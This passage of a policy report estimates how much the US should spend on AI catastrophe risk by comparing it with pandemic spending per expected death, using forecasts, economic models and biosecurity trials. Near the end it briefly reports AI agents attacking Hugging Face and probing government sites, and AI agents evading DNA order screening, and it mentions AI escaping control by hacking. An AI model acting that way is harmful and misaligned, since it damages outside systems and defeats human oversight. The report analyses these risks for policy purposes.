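| Biodefense, superforecasters' risk of an engineered pandemic | $630,000 | $211 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Biodefense, specialists' risk | $170,000 | $57 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Biodefense, extinction risk from the 2008 survey | $30,000 | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
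| COVID-19, all lost output | $1.1 million | $370 billion | $3.7 billion |
| COVID-19, output lost to legal restrictions | $130,000 | $44 billion | $0.4 billion |
| COVID-19 vaccines | $7,000–$42,000 | $2–14 billion | $0.02–0.14 billion |

The $670 billion figure is the least useful of these because it is based on past attacks, and Congress was paying for protection against much worse ones. An estimate based on past AI disasters would put expected deaths at zero. A fair comparison uses forecasts for both threats, which leaves estimates of $10 billion to $211 billion.

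The rate and the AI risk estimate should also come from the same kind of forecaster. People who worry most about extinction tend to give high probabilities for engineered pandemics too, which lowers the figure for past biodefense spending per expected death. Combining the superforecasters' $630,000 rate with an alarmed AI researcher's probability would therefore inflate the budget.

### How likely people think an AI catastrophe is

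The newest estimates are among the highest. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that same month that nobody knows how to estimate the chance but that 10 percent is "not an unreasonable estimate," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

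Others doubt that such numbers mean anything. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that the claims can't be proved or disproved. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, argues that a lethal design for a virus is a long way from a working virus, because every step of assembly can fail. Neither gives a probability, but if they put it at one in a million over ten years, the pandemic rate would imply an AI budget of about $3.5 million a year.

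Surveys are a better guide than individual statements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey in which AI experts, superforecasters and the public estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article, the experts' median estimates were 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The superforecasters' were 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 percent. Both groups roughly doubled their estimates when told to assume rapid AI progress.

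The institute had earlier brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12 percent. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects, whether or not everyone dies.

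The largest survey was of 2,778 published AI researchers. Jones reports that their median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, lists framing and overconfidence among the likely biases, and quotes critics who think the survey was designed from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley note that answers to a similar earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

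*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* reports the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median specialist gave 3 percent. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10 percent existential risk from AI over a century, multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance of disaster if it arrives.

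The table converts these forecasts into expected American deaths, under the assumptions that existential catastrophes kill everyone, that the 2026 survey's catastrophes kill exactly a tenth of Americans, and that the risk is the same every year.

| Forecast | Chance | Expected US deaths per year | Budget at $104,000 per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026, everyone dies within ten years | over 10% | over 3.3 million | about $350 billion or more |
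| AI experts, 2026, a tenth die by 2050 | 2% | 28,000 | $2.9 billion |
| Superforecasters, 2026, a tenth die by 2050 | 0.88% | 12,000 | $1.3 billion |
| Concerned group, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 870,000 | $90 billion |
| Skeptical group, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 5,200 | $0.5 billion |
| Specialists, 2022, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 129,000 | $13 billion |
| Superforecasters, 2022, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 16,000 | $1.7 billion |
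| Ord, 2020, existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 335,000 | $35 billion |

The highest budget is more than 600 times the lowest, while the estimates of American pandemic deaths differ by a factor of seven. The budget therefore depends far more on the choice of AI forecast than on the choice of pandemic rate.

Based on the 2026 survey's medians, the expected toll from AI is 12,000 to 28,000 American deaths a year, within the range of 10,000 to 71,000 for natural pandemics. Spending at the pandemic rate would give AI safety somewhat less than the four countermeasure lines receive. These are minimum figures because they assume a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, while the survey question covers any that kills more than that. If the average catastrophe killed half of humanity, the implied budgets would be five times larger.

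We can compare the risks without a pandemic death toll, because most participants in the 2022 tournament later answered a separate survey about engineered pathogens. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.13 percent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and engineered pathogens 0.8 percent. If spending against biological attacks was $2.2 billion a year, spending in proportion to these probabilities would mean 2.7 times as much for AI, or about $6 billion. Including extinction raises this to about $14 billion, because the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to kill everyone than one caused by engineered pathogens.

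### What governments spend on AI safety

The best-funded public body in the field is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, or close to $90 million. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Commission gave its AI Office an initial €46.5 million, but that office also enforces the EU's AI law and promotes European AI. Together these sums total around $150 million, and some may have grown since.

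Total US government spending on AI catastrophe risk is uncertain because science and defense agencies also fund relevant research. Shulman and Thornley, for example, mention $20 million in National Science Foundation grants for AI safety. A generous guess for the total is $100 million a year. If the ten-year risk of extinction from AI is 1 percent, that is about $300 per expected death, compared with $104,000 for pandemics. Spending per expected death would match the pandemic figure only if the ten-year risk were about 1 in 35,000.

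Even the cautious forecasts imply more spending. On the 2026 superforecasters' median, spending on AI risk at the pandemic rate would require $1.3 billion, 13 times the generous guess of about $100 million for current spending. Governments have increased their spending, though. Ord put worldwide spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at $10 million to $50 million.

### A model of optimal spending

The pandemic rate starts from what the government already does. Economists can instead start from the value of a statistical life (VSL) and ask how much spending would be best. Jones does this by treating AI as a single risk of death that people can pay to reduce. His formula multiplies three factors:

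s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income that people should spend. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. The risk is 1 percent. The value of life is a person's VSL divided by a year's consumption, or $10 million ÷ $56,000, which is about 180. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives an s of 1.8 percent.

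With the same numbers, the formula implies that each person should spend 0.01 × 1% × $10 million = $1,000 in total. For the whole country that is $335 billion, or about $34 billion a year over ten years. This almost equals the $35 billion from the pandemic rate, because the formula puts optimal spending per expected death at effectiveness times the VSL, or $100,000. The match is a coincidence, since the 0.01 is a guess. For the pandemic rate to be optimal at HHS's VSL, the government would have to believe that a 1 percent increase in spending would cut expected deaths by about 0.007 percent.

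Jones also builds a fuller model in which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion, cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The model gives no weight to future generations.

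According to both the January and March 2025 drafts, the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. That figure falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Counting one future generation, with twice the value per life, raises it to 29.5 percent.

These percentages look much too high, even using the drafts' own values. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost more than 1.5 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The drafts' calculations appear to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

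The same mistake affects the rule for when to spend nothing. Zero is optimal if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones tests this by multiplying the effectiveness of ten years' spending by what people would pay to eliminate the part of the risk that spending can remove. The baseline gives 5 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold of 1. On this test, zero becomes optimal if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective. But if people pay for all ten years, the result falls to 0.3, and zero is optimal even in the baseline.

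To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the VSL. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in a third. The simulations in the drafts use the same accounting, so a corrected version would give zero more often.

The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), claims more modestly in its abstract that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. That is over $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. In an August 2025 talk, Jones said that spending a third of that, about $100 billion, was straightforward to justify.

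A large budget may still be right, but only if it reduces risk more per dollar than the baseline assumes. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, to lower the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points costs $34 million per life saved. Nobody knows whether that reduction is realistic. Jones chose it for a program of that enormous size, and the first few billion dollars of research and testing could achieve far more per dollar.

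*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, estimates even larger sums. In their model, society would be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid the risk of AI catastrophe, even at the low probability they attribute to Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic. Like Martin and Pindyck's figure for eliminating pandemics, this is an upper limit on what safety could be worth rather than a recommended budget.

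### Paying for a tenth of a percentage point

Shulman and Thornley avoid some of these problems by starting from specific programs. Their package would reduce the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and they expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. The costs they list add up to about $320 billion:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biden's pandemic request, extended to ten years | $176 billion |
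| A national network to detect new pathogens in water | $122 billion |
| A larger budget for the biological weapons treaty | $1 billion |
| Nuclear risk | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine Ord's estimates into a 1.85 percent chance of one in the next decade. They claim that the package would lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. In a population of 330 million, that saves 181,500 expected lives:

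$400 billion ÷ 181,500 = $2.2 million per life

This is close to the $2.1 million per life that existing pandemic preparedness costs in the middle case, and is a sixth of HHS's VSL. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would lower the cost to about $440,000 per life.

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgment, and the whole argument depends on it. They defend it by imagining many worlds that fit the evidence about ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is believable for a package this large, but they don't say how much each part contributes. If the reduction were 0.01 points, each life saved would cost $22 million, slightly above the top of HHS's range.

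Their AI budget is also small, at no more than $1 billion a year. That is at least ten times what the US probably spends, but well below the $35 billion that the pandemic rate implies for a 1 percent risk. At HHS's VSL, spending $1 billion a year would break even if it saved 71 expected lives a year. That is 0.02 percent of the expected deaths if the ten-year risk is 1 percent, and about 2 percent if the risk is 0.01 percent. Someone who finds $35 billion absurd could still accept $1 billion.

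### How the pandemic benchmark differs

The table compares the annual sums for the United States. The sums from the pandemic rate and from Jones are based on a 1 percent chance of extinction within about ten years, except for Jones's figure of 1 percent of GDP, which comes from a range of scenarios.

| Starting point | Yearly spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, AI part | up to $1 billion | 0.003% |
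| Shulman and Thornley, whole package | up to $40 billion | 0.13% |
| Jones, three-factor formula, in dollars | $34 billion | 0.11% |
| Pandemic rate | $35 billion | 0.11% |
| Jones, published minimum for most scenarios | $310 billion | 1% |
| Jones, baseline in the drafts | $4.9 trillion | 15.8% |

The pandemic benchmark requires only that the government be consistent with what it already does. The calculation doesn't use a VSL of $14.1 million, so someone can reject that figure and still accept the benchmark. It also doesn't require an estimate of how much AI spending would reduce the risk, as long as that spending is about as effective as spending against pandemics.

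The pandemic rate usually gives smaller sums than using the value of a statistical life (VSL) directly, because the government spends so little on pandemics relative to the value of the lives at stake. At HHS's VSL, removing the whole 1 percent risk would be worth $4.7 trillion a year, but at the pandemic rate the government would spend less than a hundredth of that. An AI budget set at this rate would be too low if the pandemic budget is too low, as the refused requests suggest, and would waste 11 times as much if the pandemic budget is wasteful.

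## Whether willingness to pay carries over from pandemics to AI

Matching the pandemic rate means treating an expected death from AI like an expected death from disease. Critics can object that the two risks differ in how much we know about them, how far spending can reduce them, and who should pay. Spending about $1 billion a year is fairly easy to defend against these objections, but spending $35 billion is not, because nobody can show that the money would reduce the risk enough, and rules for AI developers might reduce it more at less cost.

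### Forecasts without a record

Historians have documented hundreds of epidemics since 1600, but no AI catastrophe has ever happened. A government that relied only on the historical record would prepare for pandemics but not for an AI catastrophe.

But the historical record is thin for the pandemics that matter most. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, 68 percent of expected deaths come from outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people, and the only one that large since 1900 was the 1918 influenza. The record is even thinner for biological attacks on the United States, which have killed very few people. The government already spends about $2 billion a year to guard against them, though the country has never suffered a disastrous one.

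Still, a historical record can rule out extreme claims. Pandemics have killed fewer than 2 million Americans in the past hundred years, so anyone who expects them to kill a million a year has to explain why future pandemics would be so much deadlier. A 3 percent chance of extinction from AI within ten years also means a million expected American deaths a year, but no historical record can refute that estimate.

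Averaging forecasts gives the most alarming ones a great deal of influence. If a government gives equal weight to forecasts of 1 percent and 0.01 percent, the average is about 0.5 percent, nearly all of it from the higher forecast. At the pandemic rate, the budget would be almost $18 billion, compared with $350 million under the lower forecast alone.

The lack of a record is therefore a good reason to discount AI forecasts, but not to treat the risk as zero. Someone who gives the 1 percent forecast a one-in-ten chance of being right, and assumes no risk otherwise, should use 0.1 percent. At the pandemic rate, that comes to $3.5 billion a year.

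### What the money would achieve

Pandemic spending buys things officials can count. The influenza budget, for example, maintains enough factory capacity to produce 660 million doses of vaccine ingredient within six months. By contrast, nobody can say what share of AI risk a billion dollars would remove.

Pandemic preparedness is easier to evaluate than AI safety research, but counting doses doesn't tell us how many deaths they will prevent. Britain knew exactly how much Tamiflu it had, and the drug was useless against COVID-19. Researchers can at least test a vaccine in people and model how fast it would reach them. They have no comparable way to estimate how many deaths a result in AI safety would prevent. Some AI safety research could even increase the risk, if making AI systems easier to control encourages companies to deploy more powerful ones sooner.

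The table shows how the $35 billion budget changes if AI spending averts a smaller share of deaths than the 5 percent assumed for pandemics. It assumes a starting risk of extinction of 1 percent over ten years. The last column gives the value of the lives saved, using HHS's figure of $14.1 million per life.

| Share averted | Ten-year risk that remains | American lives saved per year | Cost per life saved | Value of the lives saved per year |
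|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95% | 16,750 | $2.1 million | $236 billion |
| 0.5% | 0.995% | 1,675 | $21 million | $24 billion |
| 0.05% | 0.9995% | 168 | $210 million | $2.4 billion |

If the share is a hundred times smaller than for pandemics, saving each life costs about 15 times the value HHS places on a life. Even a share ten times smaller is too low to justify the spending.

To break even, AI spending must avert about 0.7 percent of expected deaths, however high the estimate of the risk, because the pandemic rate raises the budget in proportion to expected deaths. If the risk were ten times higher, the budget would be ten times larger and would still have to avert about 0.7 percent of the deaths.

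A smaller budget would need to prevent far fewer deaths to justify its cost. If $1 billion a year averted 0.05 percent of the deaths, it would save 168 lives at about $6 million each, less than half the value HHS places on a life. The first billion is also likely to do more good per dollar than the thirty-fifth, since governments spend so little now. No one has measured the effect of spending at either level, so it makes sense to start with a budget near $1 billion and expand it only if the research produces tests and safeguards that work.

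### When everyone could die

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from small risks, so multiplying it by a much larger risk can give a sum that nobody could pay. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

Jones deals with this by assuming that each extra dollar people give up hurts more than the last. We can see how much this matters with a simplified version of his model, in which people pay once, out of a single year's consumption. With his figures, a life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. If r is the reduction in the risk of death and w is the largest share of the year's consumption that people would give up for it, then:

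w ÷ (1 − w) = 180 × r

The left side is the well-being people lose by paying, and the right side is what they gain in safety. Simple VSL arithmetic leaves out the division by 1 − w.

| Reduction in the risk of death | Simple VSL arithmetic | With rising sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 1.8% of a year's consumption | 1.8% |
| 0.05 percentage points | 9% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 18% | 15% |
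| 1 percentage point | 180% | 64% |

The simple arithmetic is badly wrong only when a program removes the whole 1 percent risk. Averting 5 percent of that risk reduces it by 0.05 percentage points, and the error is then less than 10 percent. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is accurate enough for any reduction that a government is likely to achieve.

The death of everyone may be worse than the sum of the individual deaths, because it would also end everything people hope to leave behind, including their children's lives and any later generations. But the VSL measures what people pay for their own safety, and a person who dies in a global catastrophe loses no more of her own life than one who dies in a car crash.

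People's views on how bad extinction would be change with a little prompting. In a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, published in 2019, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50 percent when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today. Nobody has measured well what people would pay for humanity's survival on top of what they would pay for their own. If each American would pay $5 a year, that would add about $1.7 billion a year to what the government could justify spending.

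The pandemic rate includes no premium for preventing extinction. It understates the value of preventing an AI catastrophe for anyone who thinks extinction is especially bad, but the case for spending the first billion does not depend on that premium.

### Cheaper lives abroad

Charities can save lives for far less than any of these programs. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) points out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. That is 1/2,000 of a $10 million value of a statistical life, which raises the question of why anyone should spend money on AI before paying to save those lives.

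Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones uses the standard method by which governments value risks to their own citizens. The same objection would apply to almost everything a rich country does for safety. Existing pandemic preparedness costs $2.1 million per American life saved in the middle case, over 400 times the charities' price, yet few people conclude that the United States should close its vaccine stockpile and buy mosquito nets instead. The objection is a serious criticism of how little rich countries give to poor ones, but it isn't a reason to treat AI differently from pandemics.

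The charities' price of about $5,000 per life is more relevant to a donor who values all lives equally, and who should therefore count foreigners in the AI estimate too. A 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years means about 8.2 million expected deaths a year worldwide. If $35 billion averted 5 percent of them, each life would cost about $85,000, or 17 times the charities' price. A $1 billion program would match the charities if it averted 2.4 percent of the deaths, or 200,000 a year.

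The charities could not keep saving lives for $5,000 each with unlimited money either. At that price, $35 billion a year would save 7 million people, more than the number of children under five who die worldwide each year. The cost per life would rise long before spending reached that level.

### Copying a mistake

Using the pandemic rate for AI assumes the rate is reasonable. Congress has refused pandemic funding that might have saved lives for about $2.3 million each. If that was a mistake, an AI budget based on the same rate would also be too low.

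What pandemic spending implies for AI spending depends on why the pandemic budget is low. If voters would rather have other things, the rate reflects their wishes and is a fair guide to AI spending. If lawmakers doubted that the money would work, they have more reason to doubt AI spending, and the AI rate should be lower. But if elections give politicians too little reward for prevention, the pandemic budget is below what the public would want if it understood the choice, and spending on both should rise.

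The third explanation fits the record best, and it suggests how far spending per expected death might rise. If preparedness averts 5 percent of deaths, it is worth 5 percent of $14.1 million, or $705,000, per expected death. The government spends $104,000. The $705,000 is an upper limit, because the last dollars of a larger budget would save fewer lives, but it leaves a lot of room for spending to increase. The same would be true for AI if spending on it were as effective.

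Congress can partly make up for neglecting pandemic preparation by voting emergency money after people start dying, as it did for COVID-19 vaccines. It could do the same after a smaller AI disaster, but not after human extinction. If a crisis like COVID-19 comes once every 33 to 50 years and the vaccines cost $30 billion to $60 billion, emergency buying adds $0.6 billion to $1.8 billion to the average yearly cost. Counting it raises the pandemic rate from $104,000 to between $124,000 and $164,000 per expected death.

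People who think the pandemic budget is a mistake can't use it as evidence of the right amount to spend. They have to argue from the value of the lives at stake and the effect of the money, and nobody knows what effect the money would have on AI risk.

### Pandemics that AI makes more likely

The two risks also overlap. AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses, in which case it would cause some of the deaths that pandemic programs try to prevent.

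In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

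However, an AI model that scores high on a written test may be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models of the time, with some safety filters switched off. The participants spent eight weeks on tasks that simulate the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

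Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three main tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

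So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because AI models and people's skill in using them are improving.

Later evidence supports that warning. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues read the participants' conversations with the models for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that bad advice explained part of the failure. The 2026 models they tested avoided several of those mistakes. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. In contrast, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that neither of two recent models gave novices material help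 in planning how to reconstruct a virus. But Reflection was testing its own product, with a small sample and no laboratory work. No one has published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear how much the gap between computer tasks and laboratory work has narrowed.

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters had expected 27 percent of the trial's AI group to finish, about five times the true figure. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They would raise it to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that AI made novices five times more likely to succeed.

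Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. The 1.5 percent figure now looks too high, because the second group gave only 0.3 percent even though AI had already passed the test.

The next table converts these estimates into expected American deaths, using the US share of the world's population. The result depends mostly on how deadly the epidemic is, and the surveys specify only a minimum.

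| Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic | US deaths per year if it kills 100,000 people worldwide | US deaths per year if it kills 27 million, like COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (after the trial) | 8 | 2,300 |
| 0.3% (before the trial) | 13 | 3,400 |
| 0.7% (if AI makes novices five times more successful) | 29 | 7,900 |
| 1.5% (experts, if AI matches top virologists) | 63 | 17,000 |

In the worst case, a rise in the risk of these epidemics from 0.3 to 1.5 percent adds about 13,600 expected deaths to the 30,000 from natural pandemics. At the pandemic rate of spending per expected death, that would justify another $1.4 billion a year. If the four existing countermeasure lines also averted 5 percent of the extra deaths, their cost per life saved would fall from $2.1 million to $1.4 million. If the epidemics killed only 100,000 people, this added benefit would be negligible.

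Some programs, such as vaccine platforms and outbreak detection, serve both purposes because they can help whether a virus comes from a bat or from someone using AI. Britain has started to pay for the two together. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces a laboratory that will use AI to defend the country against biological threats, with up to £300 million in public money and company commitments. Its first tasks are to detect threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, the government is also providing £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures and £120 million for the AI Security Institute.

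But a vaccine does nothing against an AI system that escapes human control through hacking or manipulation. Even against an engineered pandemic that could end humanity, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that better health systems would cut the risk by only 1 percent. Pandemic spending can address both risks when AI makes a conventional epidemic more likely, but it can't replace AI safety spending. Governments should also avoid counting the full cost of a program like the British laboratory as both pandemic and AI safety spending.

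### Rules, delay and who pays

A government can reduce AI risk without spending much money. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25 percent in a world where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 0.4 percent in the same world if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

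At the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that reduction would save 850 expected lives a year worldwide, about 36 of them American. At HHS's value per life, the American lives alone are worth $500 million a year, and far more if the epidemic could be as deadly as COVID-19. The US government has moved in this direction with new rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts gave tempered praise, according to Homeland Security Newswire's listing of a November 2026 *Science* article. But screening may become less reliable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert at evading it in tests.

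AI developers can also slow down. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the software site Hugging Face in July. OpenAI paused training again in September and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Neither pause appears in any government budget, so public spending understates what society gives up for AI safety.

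Voluntary measures, however, are easy to abandon. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce it, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A binding rule would deal with that problem, but it would require public spending on inspectors who understand the technology, so spending and regulation are partly complements.

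Delaying AI would itself lead to deaths if AI would cure diseases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would prevent 5 percent of the roughly 3 million American deaths each year and raise economic growth by one percentage point. A one-year delay would then result in 150,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. It would also leave GDP about 1 percent lower, a loss of $3.1 trillion over ten years, which is equivalent to another 220,000 lives at HHS's value per life. The combined loss would be equivalent to 370,000 lives.

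A 1 percent risk of extinction means 3.35 million expected American deaths, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by more than about 11 percent. If the risk were 0.1 percent, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. Justifying a year's delay therefore requires a higher estimate of the risk than justifying a $1 billion research budget does. A two-week pause at one company would cost far less than a year's delay, but it would also reduce the risk less because competitors would continue their work.

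Economists disagree about delay for similar reasons. In earlier research, Jones found that people should accept fairly large risks if AI also lowers death rates. He cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delaying a technology can be best when its harm is irreversible, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth might get society through a dangerous period sooner. Whether delay is better depends on whether the extra time would make AI safer, and we can't determine that from any of these models.

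AI also differs from natural pandemics in that someone is creating the risk and can be charged for it. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. A 1 percent tax would raise $1 billion for every $100 billion of chips sold and slow development slightly by making computing more expensive. Nuclear power offers a precedent, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission costs roughly $1 billion a year and the companies it regulates pay most of that in fees.

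Making developers pay for safety is fairer than charging taxpayers, but it doesn't make safety cheaper. The engineers and computers cost society the same whoever pays for them, so a rule requiring companies to fund safety has to meet the same cost-per-life test as government spending. Company contributions can also be worth less than they appear. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the two companies' £200 million contribution to the British laboratory consists of credits and model access rather than cash. The credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value.

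Fees would also help with free-riding. AI safety research protects everyone, so each government has reason to leave it to others. Britain, with about a fifth of the US population, would save about a fifth as many of its own citizens with the same research. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government could collect fees from them even if no other country contributed.
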